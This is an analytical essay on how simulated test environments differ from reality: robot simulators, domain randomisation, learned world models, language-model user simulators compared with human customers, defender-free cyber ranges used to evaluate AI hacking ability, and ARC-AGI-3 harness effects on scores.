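Suppose one of the building's two lifts is out of order one day in ten, and the caretaker hangs a notice on it when it is. A robot that can read should see the notice and go to the other lift. But the engineers may regard notices as irrelevant to deliveries. Following Jakobi's method, they then hang random notices in the simulation, and on half of all trials one reads "out of order", whether or not the lift works. When that notice appears in the simulation, the chance that the lift is broken is still only one in ten, whereas in the real building it is certain.

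The best policy in the simulation is therefore to call the nearest lift and ignore the notice. A robot that understands the notice and walks on will make a needless detour nine times out of ten, so it will score lower in a test than a robot that can't read. Training in this simulation would also teach a capable robot to stop reading notices.

Minimal simulations of this kind also give little information about failures. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi applied the method to an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors. An accurate model would have to cover legs that clash, a belly that drags along the ground, and legs that push in opposite directions. Jakobi left these out because they don't happen when the robot walks properly.

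Jakobi's program instead added up the movements of all the legs on each side, giving more weight to the lower ones. Even a leg in the air contributed a little, which is physically wrong. But the quickest way to move forward in this model is to swing each leg forward high in the air and push it back close to the ground, which also works for a real robot. He reported that the controllers transferred perfectly to the real robot.

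He advised builders that they need not simulate the consequences of failure realistically and could shape them to make evolution easier. That is sensible for training, but a tester can't use such a simulator to compare two robots that both walk badly, because its builders made up what happens when a robot stumbles.

### The case for real surroundings

Some roboticists prefer to avoid simulation. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) argues that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A simulator, like the internal representations Brooks wanted robots to do without, can be out of date or incomplete. In a passage that Jakobi and colleagues quote, he also called it "a near certainty" that programs that work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues' own controllers are evidence against this, though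 they admit that a small, precise robot like the Khepera is probably far easier to simulate than many others.

Eric Jang, who worked on robots at Google, gave more practical reasons in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021). Programmers have to work to add the disorder that real rooms acquire on their own. Soft toys and tools with moving parts are very difficult to model. A team can buy a Rubik's cube for its robot to practise with, but simulating the way it twists may take several weeks. It is also hard to know whether a simulation is good enough until a real robot has tried what it learned there. Jang's team worked almost entirely with real robots for three years, and he considers the project a success.

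Jakobi objected to the time and cost of this approach. Two other researchers had needed 65 hours and a hundred generations to evolve a real Khepera robot that could drive around without hitting anything, and harder behaviours might take thousands or millions of generations. Batteries also run down, someone or something has to return the robot to its starting point, and machines break.

Jang eventually changed his mind too, because a robot with many skills is hard to test. If a robot succeeds about half the time, 300 trials measure its success rate to within nearly 6 percentage points, and 5,000 trials to within about 1.4. Experiments on real robots rarely include anywhere near 300 trials, and testing how a robot copes with different kitchens, dishes and lighting requires enough trials for each. Jang now favours realistic simulations built from real data, alongside tests on real robots.

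Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff had raised a different objection, that as robots and their tasks become more complicated, an accurate simulation will take so long to design or run that it no longer saves time. Jakobi answered that the time needed depends only on the complexity of the base set. He imagined a maze with hundreds of junctions, where flashes of light give the robot the whole route in Morse code. Navigating it would require very complicated behaviour, but the simulation would need little more than the one he had already written.

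His answer works for a known task with a simple base set, but not for general ability, where the base set includes nearly everything. The objection therefore still applies to the tests that would need simulation most. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, suggested avoiding the problem by studying agents in real software, such as operating systems and databases. These surroundings are real and experiments in them are comparatively cheap, but they contain nothing physical, such as doors, floors or weights.

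### Domain randomisation

Roboticists have revived the idea of varying whatever shouldn't matter, and call it *domain randomisation*. Tobin, Fong and colleagues used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) to train a network that finds an object on a table from a single camera picture. They trained it on hundreds of thousands of simulated pictures that looked nothing like a real room. The table, floor, robot and objects had random colours, gradients or chequered patterns. The number and position of the lights and the position and angle of the camera changed from picture to picture, and up to ten other objects lay on the table as distractions.

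On 480 real pictures, the network's estimates were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to pick up objects from a cluttered table. On simulated pictures, the error was only 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so the network still depended somewhat on the simulation. Some errors were much larger, averaging 3.2 centimetres for a tetrahedron partly hidden behind another object.

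Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height because the network judged positions from a single uncalibrated camera. Its training therefore did not teach it to cope with a higher table. They randomised the objects' colours, so the network had to recognise them by shape and size alone. This made it robust, but a network trained this way could never learn to find "the red cube".

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a mathematical description of this kind of training. Let x stand for the relevant features, such as an object's position, and e for the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. The simulator combines them into an observation o(x, e), and y is the correct answer. Training reduces the average error over all values of both:

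average over e, x and y of error( o(x, e), y )

If y doesn't depend on e, this encourages the network to ignore e. The description also assumes that x and e vary independently. This is false in the real building, because the caretaker hangs the notice on the lift only when the lift is broken. Randomising the notice makes the assumption true in the simulation by removing the connection that made the notice useful.

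An OpenAI experiment showed that varying a feature doesn't always teach a network to ignore it. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a network entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand, then used it to solve the puzzle with a real hand. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the network only carried them out. As training went on, their program automatically widened the ranges of the random features, making the simulated worlds more varied and difficult.

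The network had a memory of recent events, and Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that it was learning during use by changing the contents of this memory. If a cube is stiff, for example, a network can detect this from the first few turns and push harder. Varying a feature therefore seems to teach the network to ignore it when the best action is the same whatever the feature's value. If the best action changes and the network can work out the value, it may learn to adapt.

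Adapting is closer to general ability, which includes learning quickly in new surroundings. But the network practised adapting only to features that someone had chosen to vary. The parcel company's engineers could teach their robot to judge whether notices are reliable by making them true in some trials and meaningless in others, but only if they thought to include notices in the simulation.

OpenAI's team also found that accuracy was still necessary despite the variation. When a finger of the real hand bends, the segment nearer the palm moves before the segment at the tip, but in an earlier simulation the two moved by roughly the same amount. Akkaya and colleagues added simulated tendons and pulleys and adjusted them to match measurements from the real hand, which improved performance significantly. They also built the simulated cube from 26 separate pieces, because a real cube locks when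 one face is partly turned but snaps back into line if the misalignment is small. Jakobi's remark about cost also applies here, because handling a Rubik's cube depends on many more physical details than driving along a corridor, so the base set had to be larger.

A builder could also add noise to the controller instead of the surroundings, which removes the need to list every feature that might mislead it. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved networks to walk a simulated four-legged robot over a wall, making small random changes to their connection strengths before each trial. He then tested them on unfamiliar ground with varying grip. They performed about as well as on ordinary ground, while networks evolved without the noise did worse. Stanton used varied grip as a substitute for the difference between simulation and reality, so his result still needs to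 be tested on a real robot.

Varying the simulated surroundings remains a popular approach in 2026. In March, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released MolmoSpaces and MolmoBot, open tools for training robots in simulation. The Letter Two's *Ai2 Rethinks Robotics Training With a Simulation-First Approach to Physical AI* (2026) reports the institute's claim that its robots can do real tasks without any training on real-world data. Ranjay Krishna, who leads the team, said that most groups try to close the gap between simulation and the real world with more real data, while Ai2 made "the opposite bet" and greatly increased the variety of simulated rooms, objects and cameras. If the claim holds up, that variety covered whatever those tasks depended on, but the result would not show how the robots respond to something missing from every simulated room.

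Other developers start from a real place. In July 2026 the robotics and simulation company SceniX joined World Labs, which described its approach in *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026). Developers turn real robots and surroundings into simulations, train and test in them, and then return to the real world. This can save the parcel company from drawing its floor plan by hand. But if the engineers record the building on a Sunday, the recording will have no people in it, and a picture of a shut door won't show whether it is locked.

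### Simulators learned from video

Even a large collection of simulated rooms contains only what people have modelled or recorded. *learned sims*, an essay on robotics, argues that simulators must become more complex and varied as robots learn to handle more complex and varied settings, and expects traditional simulators to reach a limit. The alternative is to use a neural network as the simulator. It learns from video to predict the next picture from the earlier ones and the user's latest action. By repeating this step, it can generate a scene that changes as a person or robot moves through it, although nobody has programmed a floor or a wall.

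Google DeepMind announced one such model, Genie 3, in August 2025. A user describes a world in words and can then explore it in real time. Genie 3 generated the photorealistic scenes in which SIMA 2 walked to named places.

A learned simulator's features depend largely on its training videos, because its builder doesn't list the features to include. Common sights, such as light on a polished floor, may look convincing even though no programmer thought of them. But the simulator has little chance to learn about things people rarely film, and a camera doesn't directly record the weight of a parcel or the stiffness of a handle. If most doors in the videos open when someone pushes them, a simulated door will probably open too, even when a real one would be locked.

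These omissions are harder to find than those in a hand-built simulator. Engineers can read Jakobi's 300 lines and see that the simulator leaves out momentum. A learned simulator fills any gap with a plausible picture, so users can't tell by looking that a door has no lock. Jakobi's method is also hard to apply to a learned simulator. Engineers can change the written description from trial to trial, but they can't easily vary the floor's friction between two chosen values, because the model may have no separate setting for friction.

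Google DeepMind stated several limits when it announced Genie 3. Agents could perform only a restricted range of actions, and the model had difficulty simulating interactions between several independent agents. It couldn't reproduce real places with perfect geographical accuracy. Readable text often appeared only if the user's description included it, and a session lasted only a few minutes. A parcel robot tested in such a world might find unreadable office numbers, corridors that differ from the real ones, and colleagues who don't react sensibly when it approaches. The session would also end before the robot could finish a long round of deliveries.

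Google DeepMind also said that the model's visual memory lasted about a minute. Suppose the robot passes a trolley blocking a corridor, delivers a parcel elsewhere, and returns three minutes later. The robot remembers the trolley and takes a longer route, but by then the simulator may have generated a clear corridor. In that case, a robot that had forgotten the trolley would arrive sooner and score higher.

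## Simulating people and opponents

A parcel robot that only has to steer round its human colleagues can practise with crude simulations of them. It needs more realistic ones if it needs their help. Suppose the company now wants a signature for every parcel, so the robot must find the occupant of an office, or somebody willing to sign for her, and ask for a signature. The engineers can leave people out of the simulation, script them, have a language model play them, or bring in real people.

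Suppose a simulated robot has to get a signature from someone at a particular desk. If the simulation leaves that person out, the program has to grant the signature as soon as the robot reaches the desk, so the robot is rewarded for arriving and gets no practice at asking. A scripted person follows fixed rules, such as signing whenever a request contains the word "parcel". Engineers can read the rules and repeat any trial exactly, but the robot can succeed by finding the words that trigger them.

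A *user simulator* is a program that plays the human in a test. Most are now language models, which can reply to anything the robot says. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) lists their common faults, including wordiness, an inconsistent character, implausible knowledge and unreasonable patience. If the simulated occupant is too patient, the robot may still get its signature after asking the same question five times.

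Real people reward a robot for whatever works on them, but they are expensive and too slow for a robot that learns over millions of trials. Nobody can repeat a trial exactly either, because a person who has met the robot once is no longer a stranger to it.

### The same agent with people and with simulators

Developers of customer-service software mostly test it with language models playing the customer, and two studies from 2026 measured what difference this makes. Both used tau-bench, which tests *agents*, here meaning programs built on a language model that talk to a customer, look up records, and change orders or bookings within the company's rules. The test has 115 tasks in a shop and 50 at an airline. The simulated customer receives written instructions, for example to return an air purifier, and the agent must learn what the customer wants through conversation. A *success check*, the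 rule or program that decides whether a trial succeeded, then compares the company's database with the expected result.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, and everyone talked to the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then tested 31 user simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of trials with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, and succeeded in 77.8 per cent of trials with the most helpful of them. The typical gap is smaller, since 77.8 per cent is the highest of many results.

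The air purifier conversations suggest why. The human customer typed fragments, gave a name and postcode only when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the same customer in full sentences, confirmed exactly which item and order it meant, and finished in three turns. The table compares human and simulated customers across all the tasks.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
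|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach or ask for something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also often give names, email addresses and order numbers before the agent asks, and they rarely object to what the agent does. In one airline task, the human customer rejected the agent's proposed changes and kept saying that the agent had the wrong reservation. When GPT-4o played the customer and was told that a booking didn't match its trip, it apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway.

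Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". An agent isn't penalized for being unable to draw information out of a reluctant customer, just as the parcel robot isn't penalized for being unable to open doors. They did not vary the simulators' habits one at a time, so nobody knows how much each habit adds to the score. Some of the gap may also come from the people playing customers, since a paid volunteer can misread a sheet about somebody else's order in ways that a customer seeking her own refund would not.

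### Scoring a simulator

To compare simulators with people, Zhou and colleagues devised the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts describe behaviour: style, the amount of information in each message, clarification, and reaction to errors. Each part averages several measurements. If a habit appears at rate M in the simulator and rate H in people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

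Equal rates score 100. GPT-4o's polite messages score about 48, and its short ones about 7.

The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, take the difference between the two rates in each band, and average these differences, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. An average difference of 0.12, or 12 percentage points, scores 88. The sixth part measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The index is the plain average of all six parts.

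When Zhou and colleagues compared the three human groups with one another, people scored 92.7 on their index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were often no better at playing a customer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Greater general ability reliably went with a higher score only among OpenAI's models.

An index that averages six measures can hide large differences between them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an outcome error of 0.086, almost as low as the 0.081 between groups of people, but its index was only 61.9 because it behaved so unlike a person. A manager who wants a rough success rate for this agent might accept it, but a developer who used it to train an agent would be preparing the agent for customers who behave unlike real ones.

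Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the simulator's behavior on 50 of the tasks by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
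| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Outcome error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and held back a little more, but it overdid the uncertainty and showed less emotion. The drop in the index overstates the change because the formula depends on the ratio between two rates. Emotional messages fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent, a difference of fewer than one message in a hundred, but this lowered the emotion measurement from 100 to 70. The reaction score, which includes emotion, accounts for nearly four of the six points lost. The rise in outcome error is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on that formula. Zhou and colleagues describe the experiment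 as small and don't conclude that prompting can never work.

Zhou and colleagues also tested four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate users or to sound human. The agent did worse with these models than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following complicated instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulated customer is realistic.

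### Customers who disagree with the success check

After each conversation, people said whether the agent had completed the task. Their answers often contradicted the automatic check. They said the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those marked as successes. They also gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency, smoothness and overall quality whether the check had marked the conversation as a success or a failure.

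A tester needs to measure both the final state of the database and the customer's satisfaction, and should report them separately, because either can mislead. The database check accepts only one final state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem another way. It also gives the same mark for completing a request as for correctly refusing one. But the customer can't see the database, so if the agent sends a refund to the wrong card, she may leave satisfied and find out a week later.

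A language model can't replace the customer's opinion either. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did, on average, on a three-point scale of how human it seemed. Its answers also showed more willingness to use the agent again, but it was slightly less likely to mark the task as complete.

Zhou and colleagues list several limits of their study. All the human customers lived in the United States, 89 per cent gave English as their main language, and all were playing a part. Each task had only three human conversations. The counts of polite or angry messages come from matching words, and the researchers didn't check whether an angry message followed a mistake by the agent. Tau-bench has known errors in its tasks and its success check, which affect the absolute figures more than the comparison. People talked to only one agent. Five of the simulators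 also talked to a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their ranking stayed much the same.

A language model discarded conversations in which it judged that the person had played the customer badly. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If it tended to discard the most awkward customers, the published figures understate the difference between real and simulated behaviour.

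### Which people a simulator resembles

"People" is also too broad a category. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for tau-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first ran all 115 tasks with different simulators, and the agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The scores of two agents tested by different companies could therefore differ by nine points only because the companies used different simulators.

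The researchers had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. For the comparison with people, they picked 18 tasks, three from each of the six possible results, from no successes to five. The simulated success rate over these tasks was therefore 50 per cent. With American participants as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. The gaps were larger within some groups of tasks, and they ran in both directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times in five.

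Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look harder and moderate ones easier. Their way of choosing tasks probably exaggerates the first effect. The hardest group consists of tasks that the agent failed five times out of five with the simulator. A task with a true success rate of 30 per cent has a 17 per cent chance of producing that result, so some of these tasks would have looked easier on a second set of simulated runs. This selection effect less readily explains the result for moderate tasks, because luck could have pushed their simulated success rates either up or down.

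The differences between groups of people were larger than the overall gap. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator was also less accurate for the second group, with an average error across the difficulty levels of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for the first. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The difference between the dialect groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but it may not come from dialect alone because they recruited by race and dialect together.

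Success rates among people aged 18 to 34 in the other three countries ranged from 43.5 to 46.2 per cent, and the differences between countries were too small to distinguish from chance. The simulator's error was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and young speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 13.0 points for young speakers of the standard dialect. A company that tested only with the simulator would not have known that its agent served some customers worse than others.

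Simulated customers also give a misleading picture of why conversations fail. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with people. In 62.2 per cent of the failures with people, the customer alone was at fault, often through a misunderstanding or by carrying out only part of the instructions. A developer who studied simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes in changing orders and might neglect its ability to notice a confused customer.

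Changing the instructions gave mixed results here too. Asking the simulator to be less polite brought it closer to Indian and Kenyan participants but further from White Americans. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai cut its error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised its error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

### Teaching a simulator to lose patience

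Google's ConvApparel project tries to improve simulators by training them on human conversations, then tests them in a situation outside those conversations. Meshi, Balog and colleagues asked 897 paid participants to shop for clothes with an AI assistant and collected 4,146 conversations. Without telling the participants, they sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. Participants then reviewed each conversation and recorded how they had felt at every turn. They reported frustration much more often with the bad assistant.

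The project compared three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first received only written instructions, including advice to be brief and to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received, at each turn, the three human conversations most similar to the current one. The third was trained further on the human conversations.

In the main test, *counterfactual validation*, a simulator learns only from conversations with the good assistant and then talks to the bad one, which serves as a held-out environment. If the simulator has learned how shoppers behave, it should become frustrated and reject more suggestions, as the real shoppers did. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a summary on Google's research site, reports that the simulator with written instructions stayed unnaturally polite and patient. The two that used human conversations showed more frustration and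 rejected more suggestions, though neither had been given conversations with a bad assistant.

This result is more encouraging than the one for Zhou and colleagues' specialised models. Google's simulators learned from people doing the task being tested, while Zhou and colleagues' models learned from other kinds of conversation. Three of those four models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A builder will therefore probably need to collect conversations for each new setting.

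A program trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones identified nearly all the conversations produced by even the best of Google's simulators, partly from their faultless grammar. That may not matter if the agent under test responds the same way to faultless and faulty grammar. Meshi and Goldman say that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be for training, and that the next step is to train an assistant with a simulator and test it with real shoppers.

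### Networks that nobody defends

A test is easier when a simulated customer is too helpful or an opponent is missing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures their ability to break into computer systems on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack on this range would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

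AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* states that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July, AISI still listed the same three omissions.

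Leaving out the defender can change the ranking of two systems as well as their scores. Suppose both can complete all 32 steps. At each step, one has a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who then shuts it out, and the other has a 1 per cent chance. Both get full marks without a defender, but with one, the first finishes about 19 per cent of its attempts and the second about 72 per cent. Training on an undefended range would not reward a system for using the quieter method.

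AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and it has done part of this. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way through. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

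Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but it had no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It also had no real users, so no employee could notice anything odd. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI plans to correct this and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

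The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this network, since a larger budget or help from a person might have produced even better results. It doesn't apply to a company with an active security team, because the missing defenders and the head start both made the task easier. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, though he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

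*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put AI defenders into simulated networks and found that their effect depended on the scenario and the quality of their actions. The experiments covered only two scenarios at each level of difficulty and included no human defenders. A builder who adds one weak AI defender can call the range defended but hardly change the test. If the same defender appears in every training run, a system can also learn its behavior, just as the agents in CoinRun learned where the coin would be.

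### A checklist for simulated people

1. Name the people or opponents that the claim covers, including their language, age and experience. Leave people out only if no task depends on them.
2. Record some of these people doing the tasks. Use one set of recordings to build the simulator and keep another, from different people, to check it.
3. Make the simulated person hold back details until asked, and allow it to misunderstand, refuse and give up.
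4. Compare its behaviour, the agent's success rate and its ratings with those of people, separately and for each group.
5. Put it in front of a deliberately bad agent and see whether it reacts as people do.
6. Run the test with several simulators from different developers and publish the range of scores.
7. Have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with every agent, and check that the agents still rank in the same order.
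8. If the real situation has opponents, include several that respond, count the alarms a system sets off, and have skilled people play the opponent in some trials.

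## Choosing the interface, instructions and success check

A simulation can have realistic doors, floors and people and still make a task easier by doing part of the robot's work. Suppose the engineers send the parcel robot a line of text at each step, such as "door 12, shut, two metres ahead". The robot never has to find the door in a camera image or read its number. If the simulated building also pauses while the robot works out its next move, the robot can take a minute to plan even when a colleague is walking straight towards it. The robot will have neither convenience in the real building, so both are omissions.

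Such help is fair if the system will also get it in the situation the claim is about. The table applies this rule to five common kinds of help.

| What the test does for the system | What goes untested | When the help is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the scene into clean text | Seeing, and picking out what matters | The system will receive the same text in use, for example from a booking database |
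| Stops the clock while the system thinks | Acting in time | Nothing important changes during a pause in the real task |
| States the goal exactly | Working out what somebody wants | Users will write equally exact requests |
| Supplies all the needed documents | Finding information, and noticing that some is missing | Another person has the job of assembling the file |
| Manages the system's memory | Deciding what to remember | The same memory feature comes with the product, and nobody made it for the test |

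Tests of office work often supply both the goal and the documents. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments in which the model gets a detailed brief and has to find the relevant facts in several documents. Junior lawyers often get work in this form, so the help is fair if the claim is about their assignments, but not if it is about dealing with clients, who may not know what they need and may not provide the most important document.

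In robot tests, the controls can give a model a lot of help that the scores don't show. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by the company Artificial Analysis in which nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid robot. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, so the scores don't show whether any of the models could do that. The article also reports an experiment by Robocurve with real robot arms. With the original controls, OpenAI's Astra model stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. A simulator that paused between commands would have hidden much of this difference in time. Delays can matter more in places like a corridor, where people keep moving while the model thinks.

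### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026, leaves out much of this help because its makers, the ARC Prize Foundation, want to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no explanation of what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

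*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists what the benchmark's designers may put in its games: objects that persist and collide, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and things that pursue goals. The designers leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". They also avoid resemblances to existing games, and they keep their own names for the games private because a name might give away the goal.

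Some simplifications, such as leaving doors open, make a test easier, but leaving out language makes it harder for a language model by removing what it knows best. Having read every guide to video games gives a system little advantage in these games. However, the games can't test whether a system makes good use of learned facts, which a robot in an office would need to do. The designers also kept some features that help the player. Nothing in a game moves until the player does, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes, and every cell has one exact colour.

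*DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much of the difficulty comes from the grid. It rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. The same model had scored 0.4 per cent on a harder set of ARC-AGI-3 games in the original format. People needed fewer moves than AI systems in the original games, but not in the text versions. Clean text therefore seems to account for much of the difference, though the translation lost some of the spatial logic, and short strings are also easier to keep in memory than pictures with 4,096 cells.

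### What the human baseline means

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept a game only if at least two finished every level without having seen it before. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the play records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

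The score for a level depends on the number of moves. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves the system made, the score is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that needs 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes at no cost to its score.

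The choice of baseline greatly affects the score. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later changed it to the median of the players who completed the level. If five people complete a level in 10, 12, 16, 20 and 30 moves, a system that takes 16 scores 56 per cent against the second-best player and 100 per cent against the median. Even the median is stricter than a typical player's performance, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

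### One model, two harnesses

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that sends it each frame, carries out its moves and manages its memory. ARC Prize at first said that its official scores would use no harness, which in practice meant a minimal one that gave every model the same short instructions and no tools.

Researchers had designed harnesses around a few of the public games. One from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that specially engineered harnesses are not a valid way to measure progress towards general intelligence, because their success doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

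OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the minimal harness was holding models back, and looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. The model reasons in private text before each move, but the harness deleted this text afterwards, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That is about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each, and one level of a public game takes people about 50 moves, so a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

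OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the private reasoning and using *compaction*, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models.

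| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The last row suggests that preserved reasoning can't be the whole explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. Compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have caused the increase.

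With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. However, the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent come from different harnesses, though many reports compared them. One was by TNW, which later corrected the impression in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to 62.7 per cent for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

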